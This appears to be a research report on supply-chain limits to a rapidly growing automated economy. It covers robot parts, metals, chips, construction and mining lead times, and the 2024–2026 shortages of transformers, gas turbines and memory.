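| Input | World output a year | Need per humanoid | Main present uses | Humanoids a year if robots got all of it | Years at a one-year doubling time |
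|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | 215,000 tons | 4 kg | electric cars, wind turbines | 54 million | 12 |
| Memory | 40 billion gigabytes | 128 gigabytes | data centers, phones, computers | 310 million | 14 |
| Advanced logic chips | 10 million wafers | 1/100 wafer | phones, data centers | 1 billion | 16 |
| Electrical steel | 13.4 million tons | 10 kg | motors and generators | 1.3 billion | 16 |
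| Copper | 29 million tons | 10 kg | buildings, electrical equipment | 2.9 billion | 17 |

### Counting the factories too

Metals look abundant in the table partly because it counts only robots. In Binder's simulation of a fast-growing automated economy, robots are 1.4 percent of output. If the enclave adds $10 billion of equipment in its first year, that share would be $140 million, or 2,800 humanoids at $50,000 each. They would contain 28 tons of copper in total. The enclave's factories, power plants and machine tools would need far more.

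The world invests roughly $30 trillion a year in buildings and equipment, 3,000 times what the enclave invests in its first year. If each dollar of the enclave's equipment used as much copper as the average dollar of world investment, the enclave would use about 10,000 tons in its first year. It would need the world's entire copper output after 11.6 doublings. Heavy industry probably uses more copper per dollar than houses and offices do. If the enclave used four times the average, it would reach that point two doublings sooner, at 9.6 years. The same arithmetic applies to electrical steel and any other material that goes mainly into buildings and equipment.

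On this basis, reducers last longer than in the first table. An enclave that starts with 2,800 humanoids a year reaches the ceiling of 500,000 after 7.5 years, if nobody else wants reducers. Copper would last only two to four years longer.

The chip count also has to cover the whole enclave, because the AI that runs it needs data centers. World chip sales were roughly $800 billion in 2025. Even if chips were 5 percent of the cost of new equipment, ten times the share that Binder gives data centers, the enclave's demand would take 10.6 years to reach that level. McKinsey likewise sees integration and safety certification, rather than scarcity, as the main problem with robot computers. But its analysis covers robot parts, and an enclave would also have to bid against the companies building AI data centers.

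### Buyers who will not give way

No enclave could buy the whole world's output of anything important. The shortage comes one doubling sooner if other buyers keep half the output, and 3.3 doublings sooner if they keep 90 percent. If other buyers kept 90 percent of reducers, the enclave would have 1.6 doublings left of the five in the first table, or about ten months at a six-month doubling time. Four-legged robots already take about a tenth of the world's planetary reducers, more than three times as many as humanoids do. Robot arms in ordinary factories also need reducers, so an enclave that bought every reducer could halt production of machines that some of its own suppliers use.

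How long an enclave can grow before supply runs short depends on how much spare supply there is, as copper and ordinary steel show. According to Metal Radar's *Global copper market in 98kt surplus in H126*, the world produced 98,000 tons more refined copper than it used in the first half of 2026, or about 200,000 tons a year at that rate. An enclave that started by using 10,000 tons a year and doubled its use annually would outgrow that surplus in just over four years. After that, it would have to take copper from other users or wait for more production.

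Steelmakers, by contrast, had 640 million tons of excess capacity in 2025, about a quarter of world capacity, according to the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*. An enclave that used steel at the average rate would start with about 600,000 tons a year and could double its use every year for ten years before it used up the excess. A six-month copper surplus is a crude measure of slack, since higher prices would bring out more scrap, but the extra scrap would have to increase the available copper about 50-fold to match steel.

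Other demand for copper is growing. S&P Global's *Substantial Shortfall in Copper Supply Widens* (2026) projects that data centers and defense will need another 4 million tons a year by 2040. A billion humanoids in operation would need 1.6 million.

The car industry is a large competing buyer of rare-earth magnets. Argus Media reported a forecast that electric vehicles worldwide would use just over 60,000 tons of them in 2025, while SMM's *NdFeB Production May Increase Slightly in 2025* projected 75,000 tons for China alone. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, but on either figure cars take more than a quarter of the world's supply. Argus Media put humanoid robots' use at less than 35 tons.

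The supply open to an enclave also depends on where it is. According to the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, China made 94 percent of the world's sintered magnets in 2024, the strong type that high-performance motors need. An enclave that could not buy from China would run short of these magnets about four doublings sooner.

### Substitutes, simpler robots and dexterous hands

An enclave can also delay a shortage by using less of the scarce input in each machine. Halving the amount delays the shortage by the time the enclave takes to double in size. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan cut its total demand for rare earths by 30 percent, which the IEA cites as a success. A cut of that size would delay an enclave's shortage by half a doubling time, or six months if the enclave doubles every year.

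Repeated savings delay the shortage more than a single saving does. If the need per machine falls at a continuous rate q, the denominator of the formula becomes g − h − q. To help as much as a supply that doubles every two years, engineers would have to remove about 30 percent of the remaining reducers from each robot every year. They could probably do that once or twice, but not for a decade.

Replacing an input completely can help more, if the replacement is more plentiful. Induction motors work without rare-earth magnets. Adamas Intelligence notes that they need more copper, but in the table for humanoids, copper supply allows five more doublings than magnet supply. Aluminum can replace copper in power cables.

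The enclave may not need many humanoids. A wheeled robot needs no reducers for hips, knees or ankles. Denain and Rivière note that warehouses and light manufacturing don't require very dexterous hands, and that good software has allowed robots with simple grippers to do precise work. If each robot needed only a third as many reducers, the ceiling would rise to 1.5 million robots a year and the shortage would come 1.6 doublings later.

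Some manufacturers are moving in the opposite direction. The supply plan in Figure's *BotQ* allows for about 30 actuators (units that combine a motor with gears or screws) per robot. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey. Denain and Rivière put the number at about 50 in each hand. They estimate that hands this complex could require three or more times as many reducers, which would bring the shortage forward from five doublings to 3.4, or from five years to 3.4 at a one-year doubling time.

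Most of the extra reducers would be tiny ones for the fingers, and existing factories may have little capacity to make them. If each of 50 hand actuators needed a strain wave reducer, a robot would need 62, including the 12 in Epoch's basic design. The world's 12 million reducers a year would then be enough for only 194,000 robots, even if every factory could switch to the smaller size.

Some companies avoid shortages of a finished part by making it themselves. 1X's *NEO Factory* describes a plant in California that makes its own motors, so the world's output of servo motors does not directly limit how many robots it can build. The plant still needs magnets, copper and electrical steel for those motors.

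## How long it takes to expand supply of chips, bearings, motors and metals

How soon an enclave runs short of a part depends heavily on h, the growth rate of supply. For the next few years, h depends mostly on plants that companies have already started to build, because a new plant takes a year or more to open.

Adding capacity takes anywhere from under a year for a car factory in China to decades for some mines. Published figures often disagree because they cover periods with different start or end points.

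### Chip plants

C.C. Wei, chairman of TSMC, the largest maker of advanced processors, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new chip plant, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A decision to build therefore takes three to five years to have its full effect on supply.

Other estimates are shorter because they cover less of the process. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* gives the time from the start of construction to the start of production as usually 12 to 16 months for fabs in Taiwan and mainland China, and typically more than 24 for American and European ones. These figures exclude design, permits and the increase to full output. They also appear alongside a cost comparison for 28-nanometer chips, which are much simpler than AI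 chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives estimates from Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on nearly 300 fabs. The estimates include permits and design.

| Region | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
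| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |

Older records show a much smaller gap between countries. TrendForce cites a study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from groundbreaking to production was 736 days in the United States, 654 in Taiwan and 584 in Japan. Exyte's US figure for construction matches the study's average, but its figure for Taiwan is about eight months shorter than the study's. Taiwanese builders may have become faster since then, as McKinsey's similar estimate suggests, or Exyte may be describing an unusually good project.

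Explanations for the gap also differ. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte told Semiconductor Digest that the main reason was experience. Taiwanese construction drawings leave out about half of what Western ones contain, because the crews already know it. Tom's Hardware blames slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction in the United States. McKinsey also mentions working hours and strict regulation, but considers permits less important because companies can obtain them while they build. In Exyte's figures, pre-construction work accounts for 8 months of the 19-month gap between the United States and Taiwan.

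After a fab's building is finished, its machines still have to be installed and connected. A large fab holds about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for power, gases and other supplies. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but it did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, at least 14 months later.

TSMC's timelines for new fabs vary widely. *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes a filing in which $14 billion goes to tools and equipment, most of it in 2030. *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* (Liu) reports that in October 2026 the company announced another fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, which would start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. TSMC chose the 2031 date for Texas, so it is weak evidence of how fast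 the company could build there.

The quickest way to add supply is often to change what an existing plant makes. For example, TSMC is converting machines from making 5-nanometer chips to making 3-nanometer chips. This avoids the wait for a new building, but leaves less capacity for the older chips.

### Reducers, bearings, motors and magnets

Production of robot parts should be quicker to expand than production of chips. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, so a Western enclave might do better to buy old factories than to build new ones.

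These figures come mainly from car plants, and a reducer factory needs more precise machinery. But reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometers, not nanometers, and do not need clean rooms, so their plants are probably more like car factories than chip fabs. Denain and Rivière expect parts shortages to start easing only after the first year or so of a surge in demand.

Comparable figures for bearing and motor factories are hard to find. A maker of ordinary bearings can often add a production line to an existing plant. Precision bearings, like reducers, need hardened steel ground to very fine tolerances. A new plant for precision bearings or servo motors might take one to two years, but this is only a guess.

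For motors, magnet supply may take longer to expand than the motor factory. The best rare-earth magnets undergo a treatment called grain boundary diffusion to improve their performance. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), only one company outside China supplies the equipment for it, reportedly at more than ten times the cost and with a longer wait. After the equipment arrives, the plant still has to tune its process until the magnets pass certification, which often takes a long time.

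An enclave could easily afford expensive magnets, since the IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by only 0.1 percent. But even a buyer that can pay ten times as much for the equipment has to wait for its only supplier to build it.

### Mines

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) covers 232 mining projects from S&P Global's records. The 203 that had opened took an average of 14 years from discovery to production. The other 29 have been through feasibility studies but have not opened, and if they start when expected, they will have taken nearly 30 years on average. Copper mines average about 17 years, according to S&P Global (2025). In an earlier S&P Global sample of 127 mines, the time ranged from six to 32 years.

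The average time to develop a mine depends heavily on which mines the researchers include. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives an average of 19.1 years in the United States and 15.5 worldwide. *United States Ranks Next to Last in Development Time for New Mines* (S&P Global, 2024), which covers minerals for the energy transition, gives an American average of 29 years.

Manalo's 2025 article also reports that mines opening in 2020–2024 took nearly three times as long as those opening in the 1990s. The real increase is probably smaller. The 2026 study makes a similar comparison but includes only deposits found in 1990 or later, so a mine in its sample that opened in 1998 took at most eight years from discovery, however long other mines took at the time.

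According to S&P figures cited by Crux Investor, developing a mine takes 16.3 years on average, of which discovery, exploration and related work take 12.3. That leaves about four years for the later stages, so an enclave that bought a well-explored deposit could have metal much sooner than the averages suggest, if it could get permission to dig.

The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona shows how long permission can take. Its owners hoped to open the mine 35 years after the deposit's discovery, in 2030, but the date may slip to the mid-2030s. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and federal agencies have paused or withdrawn permits. In Ecuador, the government revoked the Loma Larga gold project's environmental license in 2025, four months after issuing it, because of local protests.

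Other mines were delayed by a lack of money. The Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia completed its feasibility study in 2011 but did not open until 2018, partly because its owners struggled to raise funds, according to S&P Global. A rich enclave could have avoided most of that delay by funding the mine itself.

### Which delays could shrink

| Part of the delay | What could shorten it | What would remain |
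|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | AI-drafted plans, government priority | public hearings, lawsuits, local opposition |
| Construction | night shifts, prefabricated sections, experienced crews | concrete that needs time to harden, deep mine shafts |
| Equipment orders | a higher bid, upgrades to old machines | the limited output of a few toolmakers |
| Commissioning and ramp-up | computer simulation, faster diagnosis of faults | the time each test batch takes |
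| Worker training | training during construction, robots with copied skills | very little |
| Mineral exploration | more drilling at once, better analysis of rock samples | the location and depth of the ore |

American fab builders would save 19 months if they matched Taiwan's speed, according to Exyte's figures. Spending more and working at night could save some of that time. AI could help with experience, since a system that had learned from one project could direct the next hundred. Blaschitz recommends testing a detailed computer model of a fab during the design phase to find problems before construction.

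Ramp-up is harder to shorten. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps and takes roughly three months to make, so engineers who change an early step may wait nearly that long to see the effect on finished chips. They can test single steps sooner and try many variations at once, and AI engineering would probably help most with that work. But if each round of changes depends on the finished chips from the round before, they can complete only about four rounds a year.

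Training workers seldom adds to the time needed to expand supply. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories producing 10 million humanoid robots a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff. But most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and the staff could train during the year or so it takes to build the factories.

### How delay limits growth

Suppose an enclave reinvests all its output, and each dollar of working equipment produces a dollars of new equipment a year. The new equipment starts work τ years after the enclave commits the resources to it. What starts work today therefore depends on the size of the enclave τ years ago:

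dK/dt = a × K(t − τ)

If the enclave grows steadily at a continuous rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ) at that time. This gives

g = a × e^(−gτ)

Since g is on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is by trial and error. With a = 1 and a one-year delay, g is about 0.57, because e^(−0.57) is also about 0.57.

| Delay in years | Growth rate if a = 1 | Doubling time | Growth rate if a = 2 |
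|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.7 years | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2.6 years | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 4.0 years | 0.22 |

When delays are long, more productive equipment raises growth surprisingly little. With a ten-year delay, doubling the equipment's productivity, *a*, raises the growth rate from 0.17 to 0.22, while halving the delay to five years raises it to 0.27.

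The table is too pessimistic for an enclave that waits for only some of its inputs. Suppose it can make nine tenths of each addition without delay, but has to pay for the bought-in tenth two years ahead. With a = 1, the growth rate then solves

g × (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(2g)) = 1

Growth is 0.74, well above the 0.43 for an enclave whose equipment all takes two years. If the tenth of the equipment bought from outside takes five years, growth is 0.49.

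To grow this fast, however, the enclave must order the parts it will need when it is much larger. With a two-year delay, it must order more than four times what it currently needs, and with a five-year delay, more than 11 times. Someone would have to pay for these orders in advance.

### Build time and queue time

A buyer's lead time includes the time the order waits before work begins and the time to make the product. Binder leaves the wait out of its growth calculations, arguing that backlogs of several years for aircraft, turbines and transformers measure only the length of the queue. Leaving it out suits steady growth better than the start of a boom, when suppliers have not yet expanded.

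The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. According to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, building and testing one took about 22 weeks, and the company is cutting this to 15 or 16, partly by reducing tests. But buyers wait more than a year. By July 2026, ASML had sold nearly all its planned EUV output for 2027 and had many orders for 2028. A customer who ordered at the end of 2026 would probably wait at least three times as long as the machine takes to build.

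The two kinds of time are related, because a machine built faster frees factory space sooner. ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year. At 22 weeks each, about 27 would be in progress at once. If each took 15.5 weeks, the same space could produce about 92 a year. ASML plans to expand capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and is considering another 30 percent in 2028. Managers said on the July call that both increases would fit in existing clean rooms (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Because the newer models are faster, the machines ASML ships in 2027 should add about 45 percent more chipmaking capacity than those it ships in 2026.

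Binder is right that a shorter build time helps, and AI engineering might cut it further, but in this case demand for ASML's machines rose faster than supply. In July, the company's finance chief called 85 machines a good balance between what customers wanted and what suppliers could manage. By October, the chief executive no longer expected planned supply for 2027 or 2028 to fully meet demand, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

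A backlog can grow quickly when orders double every year. Suppose a toolmaker starts with 65 orders a year and fills them all. If orders then double yearly while output grows by 30 percent a year, two years later the toolmaker builds 110 machines and receives 260 orders. The backlog accumulated over those two years is 195 machines, or 1.8 years of output at the latest rate. A year later the backlog is about four years of output, even if each machine takes only 15 weeks to build.

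An enclave could pay more to move up a supplier's queue, which would make another customer wait longer. This would work best while the enclave was small, since a buyer that already takes most of a supplier's output has few other customers to displace. Some suppliers might refuse. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company did not favor particular customers while capacity was tight.

Prices may also react late. ASML's finance chief said strong demand gave the company more freedom to raise prices, but long order lead times would delay the effect. A buyer watching only prices could therefore miss the rise in demand and find the order book already full, as many buyers of transformers, gas turbines and memory chips have in recent years.

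### Why growth becomes uneven

An enclave can alternate between fast and slow growth if its suppliers respond late to demand and then build large plants. Suppose an enclave wants to double its equipment every year and needs one gear for each unit it adds. Gear makers can produce eight gears a year. In year 5, they turn orders away for the first time and start building plants that will increase their capacity tenfold when they open three years later.

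| Year | Equipment at start of year | Gears wanted | Gears available | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 7 | 32 | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 100% |
| 9 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| 10 | 160 | 160 | 80 | 50% |

After ten years, the enclave has 240 units of equipment instead of 1,024. The gear makers have half of their new capacity idle in year 8, which would probably push prices down and make them cautious about the next expansion just when the enclave needs them to start it.

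With many inputs, the slow years could come more often, because gears might run short one year and chips two years later. Delays can also add up along a supply chain. A chipmaker short of capacity orders machines from toolmakers, which may then have to expand their own plants and wait for their own suppliers. A TSMC executive said in September 2026 that the company's forecast of its equipment needs had nearly doubled within six months, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). A toolmaker that had planned for the first forecast could have supplied only about half of what TSMC later wanted.

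An enclave could smooth its growth somewhat by buying early. In the example, the gear makers could make 17 more gears in the first three years than they do. If the enclave bought and stored those gears, it could double again in year 5 and would run short in year 6 instead. Early purchases would also fill the gear makers' order books from the first year, giving them a reason to start expanding before the shortage.

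## Shortages of transformers, gas turbines and memory chips, 2024–2026

The AI data-center boom is a fairly close match for an automated enclave's trade with the human-run economy, though no enclave has bought anything yet. A few very rich companies are doubling their purchases while most of their suppliers expand slowly. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that capital spending by the big cloud companies will rise by 98 percent in 2026. That is about as fast as the enclave grows in the earlier examples. Between 2024 and 2026, transformers, gas turbines and memory chips were all in short supply. Transformers and turbines became more expensive and took a very long time to arrive, while memory prices rose to several times their earlier level.

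### Transformers

A transformer raises or lowers the voltage of electricity, and neither a power plant nor a data center can connect to the grid without one. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts the average American wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid (Garrett, 2026, *Power Transformer Lead Times Hit Record Highs*). Four years earlier the wait was about six months (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the grid fix at $1 trillion*).

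Demand for power-plant transformers has nearly quadrupled since 2019, but prices of power transformers have risen by only 77 percent. Most of that increase seems to have come by 2024, when NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers*, a report by a US government advisory council, put the rise since the start of the pandemic at 80 percent. Data centers are therefore only part of the explanation. Utilities also need transformers to replace old ones and to connect wind and solar farms.

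Data centers are a fast-growing group of buyers of electrical equipment. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*, reports a Wood Mackenzie forecast that the American market for data-center electrical equipment could grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030, or about 30 percent a year. The grid division of GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, took more than $5 billion of data-center orders in the first half of 2026, over twice as much as in all of 2025.

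Manufacturers are spending billions of dollars on new factories. But large transformers need a special steel for their cores, and only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, produces it. Some of the new supply for American buyers comes from factories abroad. After GE Vernova took full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec, it booked $800 million of American orders to be filled by its plants in other countries. In October 2026 it announced a $9 billion deal to buy Trench Group, another manufacturer of high-voltage equipment (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). The takeover would increase GE Vernova's own capacity without adding to the world's supply.

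In Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, some brokers deny there is a real shortage and blame utilities for considering too few suppliers. GE Vernova's use of foreign plants suggests they are partly right, because a factory abroad had room for orders that American plants could not fill soon.

### The Johns Hopkins forecast

In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) of Johns Hopkins University estimate how far the American supply of transformers, converters, inverters and backup power units could fall short by 2030. They project how much equipment new power plants, data centers and car chargers will need, and add replacements for units that wear out. They then use the amount of copper, steel and other materials in each type of equipment to calculate the total needed, and compare it with the amount manufacturers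 are likely to get. They count materials because manufacturers publish little about their factories' capacity.

If electricity demand grows fast, manufacturers would fall 28.5 percent short of supplying the equipment needed in 2030. The shortfall for transformers would be 14.5 percent, or 25 percent if a trade dispute cut off 70 percent of the materials from less reliable partner countries.

The model shows no transformer shortage under moderate growth. However, in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin says transformer shortages are likely by 2030 even without the fastest growth. The difference probably arises because the model allocates scarce materials to transformers first, so most of the shortage falls on other equipment. In the fast-growth case, the shortfall in that other equipment is 78 percent in 2030.

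Tuddenham reports that data centers could account for as much as two-thirds of the total shortfall. In the fast-growth case, the equipment that operators of data centers and car chargers install themselves makes up only about 15 percent of the shortfall, so the larger figure presumably includes the power plants and grid connections that serve data centers.

Copper is the first material to run short in the model, in 2027, because the model holds grid-equipment makers to roughly their past share of the supply and leaves out prices. By the study's figures, all the equipment needed in 2030 would contain less than 150,000 tons of copper, or about half a percent of what the world produced in 2025. Equipment makers could probably outbid builders and carmakers for that much. But the model also leaves out limits on factory capacity and skilled labor, so the true gap could be larger.

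Yao and Dvorkin also tested what would happen if the manufacturers got 6.75 percent more copper. The total gap shrank only from 28.5 to 26 percent, because steel then became the limit.

### Gas turbines

Large gas turbines drive many of the power plants that utilities are building to meet demand from data centers. GE Vernova is one of three companies that make most of these turbines. Its order book includes firm orders and slot reservations, for which customers pay to hold a place in the production schedule. The book grew from 55 to 62 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025, according to GE Vernova (2025), and to 83 gigawatts by the end of that year. It reached 116 gigawatts by mid-2026, according to the company's July earnings call (GE Vernova, 2026).

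At that point the company expected that by the end of the year it would be mostly sold out through 2030, and it was signing agreements for 2031. A customer who ordered a large turbine in July 2026 could expect it in about 2031, and might need another 18 months to install it and bring it into service. The 116 gigawatts equal almost six years of output at the company's latest production rate. The toolmaker in the earlier example built a backlog in the same way when its orders doubled every year.

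Turbine orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20 percent more per unit of power than those in the last quarter of 2025. Part of the increase came from a shift in orders toward small turbines and the equipment that goes with large ones.

GE Vernova had been producing about 3 gigawatts of gas turbines a quarter. It planned to reach 5 gigawatts a quarter, or 20 a year, in the second half of 2026, then 24 a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030. After the initial jump, output would grow about 11 percent a year. The company is installing about 400 new machines in its existing factories, and its suppliers of castings and forgings have to expand too.

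Data centers account for only about a fifth of the 116 gigawatts on order, although some utilities in the queue are also buying turbines to serve them. That fifth is more than a year of output at the new rate, so a fast-growing buyer can add a year to everyone's wait even when most orders come from others.

In October 2026, GE Vernova's chief executive said turbine orders and reservations had slowed, according to Martucci. Demand may have been weakening, or customers may have been reluctant to commit to turbines that would arrive in 2031 or later. The company's total backlog, which includes grid equipment and servicing, still grew from $176 billion in July to $197 billion, as ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports.

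### Memory chips

Computers use DRAM as working memory and flash for storage. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. According to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*, prices began rising in the first half of 2025, when manufacturers stopped making older types of DRAM, and the increases then spread to all the ordinary types.

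By November 2025 DRAM makers had almost no stock left, and TrendForce (2025) forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 45–50 percent that quarter. It forecast a further rise of 90–95 percent for the next quarter, as I-Connect007 reported. Together, the two increases would nearly triple the price in six months. The price of one common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

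Quarterly DRAM sales rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix Maintains Top DRAM Market Share for Third Consecutive Quarter*) to more than $192 billion a year later (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). In late 2025, Counterpoint Research predicted that sales of all memory would total a little over $400 billion in 2026, but DRAM sales alone passed that in the first three quarters.

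Early in the boom, AI companies mainly wanted HBM. Then AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using other software, created demand for ordinary servers full of standard DRAM. By the second quarter of 2026, HBM prices were lower than a year before, while ordinary DRAM prices were rising sharply, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. Manufacturers moved production toward servers, and the shortage spread to almost every kind of memory.

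Makers of phones and personal computers lost the most. Their shipments fell by about 20 percent, and Samsung's phone division made a loss in the same quarter that the company as a whole earned a record of about $80 billion. PC makers may get even less DRAM in 2027 as manufacturers shift more capacity to servers, according to a Taiwanese news report, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026).

Reports from late 2026 seem to conflict on DRAM supply. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected the leading makers to supply 30 to 50 percent less DRAM for two or three quarters, while TrendForce expected total shipments to keep growing. Both could be right if Han's sources meant the DRAM left over for smaller buyers without long-term contracts.

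Price increases were slowing by then. TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would rise 10–15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 and 0–5 percent a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Neither TrendForce nor Counterpoint predicted a fall.

The cloud companies could afford the higher prices, but paying them limited their own growth. In August 2026, TrendForce estimated that memory would take 47 percent of their capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, when total spending would rise by another 50 percent. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory and $105 on everything else in 2026, then $202 and $95 in 2027. The whole increase in 2027 would go to memory makers, leaving less than in 2026 for processors, buildings and power. An enclave that kept growing after its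 turning point, when an input becomes scarce, could likewise have to spend a growing share of its budget on that input, leaving less for everything else.

### How much supply responded to price

The price elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1 percent. The best data are for flash memory. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that flash revenue rose about fivefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the amount of memory shipped rose by 14 percent. The average price must therefore have risen about 4.4-fold, which gives an elasticity of ln(1.14)/ln(4.4), or 0.09.

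Single-quarter DRAM figures give similar or somewhat higher values. The table uses an assumed 3 percent for the rise in Samsung's shipments, which I-Connect007 describes as "low single digits". The third row combines revenue figures from TrendForce with shipment figures from Counterpoint.

| Product and period | Rise in price | Rise in quantity | Elasticity of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, year to third quarter of 2026 | 340% | 14% | 0.09 |
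| Samsung's DRAM, fourth quarter of 2025 | 40% | 3% | 0.09 |
| All DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | 20% | 4% | 0.2 |
| Flash, third quarter of 2026 | 16% | 6% | 0.4 |

These values probably overstate the effect of the price increases. Memory output grows even in ordinary years, as manufacturers fit more memory onto each wafer. Some or all of the 14 percent might have happened anyway. The higher values for the third quarter of 2026 may reflect expansions that companies began much earlier.

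The earlier example of an enclave that is the main buyer of its inputs assumed an elasticity of 2, and the enclave's purchases grew at 0.25 a year. With an elasticity of 0.1, they would grow at only 0.06.

Supply responds more when producers have several years to adjust. GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output about 2.5-fold between early 2026 and 2030. Even if turbine prices doubled over the whole boom, the supply elasticity would be about 1.3. But an enclave that doubled every year would be 16 times as large after four years.

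Such an estimate isn't possible for transformers without figures for total output. Judging the shortage by the 77 percent rise in price would underestimate it, because a manufacturer with a waiting list of more than two years is charging less than its most impatient customers would pay.

### Why suppliers expanded cautiously

Manufacturers in all three industries have reason to fear a glut. American power companies ordered far too many gas turbines around 2000, and orders then collapsed. In 2017, GE Vernova's former parent, General Electric, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business after demand for turbines fell. Samsung's chip division lost about $11 billion in 2023, when memory prices slumped after the pandemic. Transformer makers had long served a country where electricity use grew only 1 or 2 percent a year, and Dvorkin says their profit margins are thin.

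A new factory has to earn money long after the current surge in orders ends. Memory and logic chip plants take years to build, and a turbine factory can operate for decades. GE Vernova's managers said in July that they expected supply and demand for large turbines to be well balanced over the next five to six years, and that they would need some of the new capacity in the 2030s to service turbines they had already sold. That makes their expansion less risky, but it also suggests they were not counting on new orders to continue at the same rate.

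In the autumn of 2026 there were signs that the boom might be nearing its peak. Turbine orders slowed, and TechRadar reported that the chairman of Transcend, a memory-module maker, expected memory prices to level off. These signs gave suppliers another reason not to commit to new plants, though they came too late to explain why companies had expanded slowly until then.

Suppliers can also profit from expanding slowly. Samsung has 38 percent of DRAM revenue. If its rivals' supply elasticity is 0.1, the earlier formula for a large seller implies that Samsung would lose revenue by producing more whenever the elasticity of market demand is below about 0.3. Demand may well be that inelastic, since phone and PC shipments fell by only about 20 percent while memory prices rose several-fold, though manufacturers also put less memory in some devices. An enclave whose machines could not run without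 a certain part would have even less elastic demand for it, so a dominant supplier might earn more by keeping the part scarce.

Caution slowed growth, but a bolder company would still have faced some of the same delays. GE Vernova began hiring workers about a year before its new capacity opened so that they could train beside experienced staff, and it also depends on foundries for castings.

### How buyers adapted

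Buyers first tried to secure a place in the queue. GE Vernova says customers' down payments are funding its entire turbine expansion. In the second quarter of 2026, down payments and other changes in working capital brought it $6.4 billion in cash. An enclave could also use down payments to pay for its suppliers' new machinery. But money may not be enough, since GE Vernova had plenty of cash and still chose to add machines to its existing buildings.

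Memory buyers signed multi-year contracts. By late 2026, price caps in such contracts covered nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to TrendForce figures in 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), a Chinese news report. These contracts protect the large buyers and reassure manufacturers about future demand, but they leave less memory for everyone else. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reported that the contracts would worsen the imbalance in 2027.

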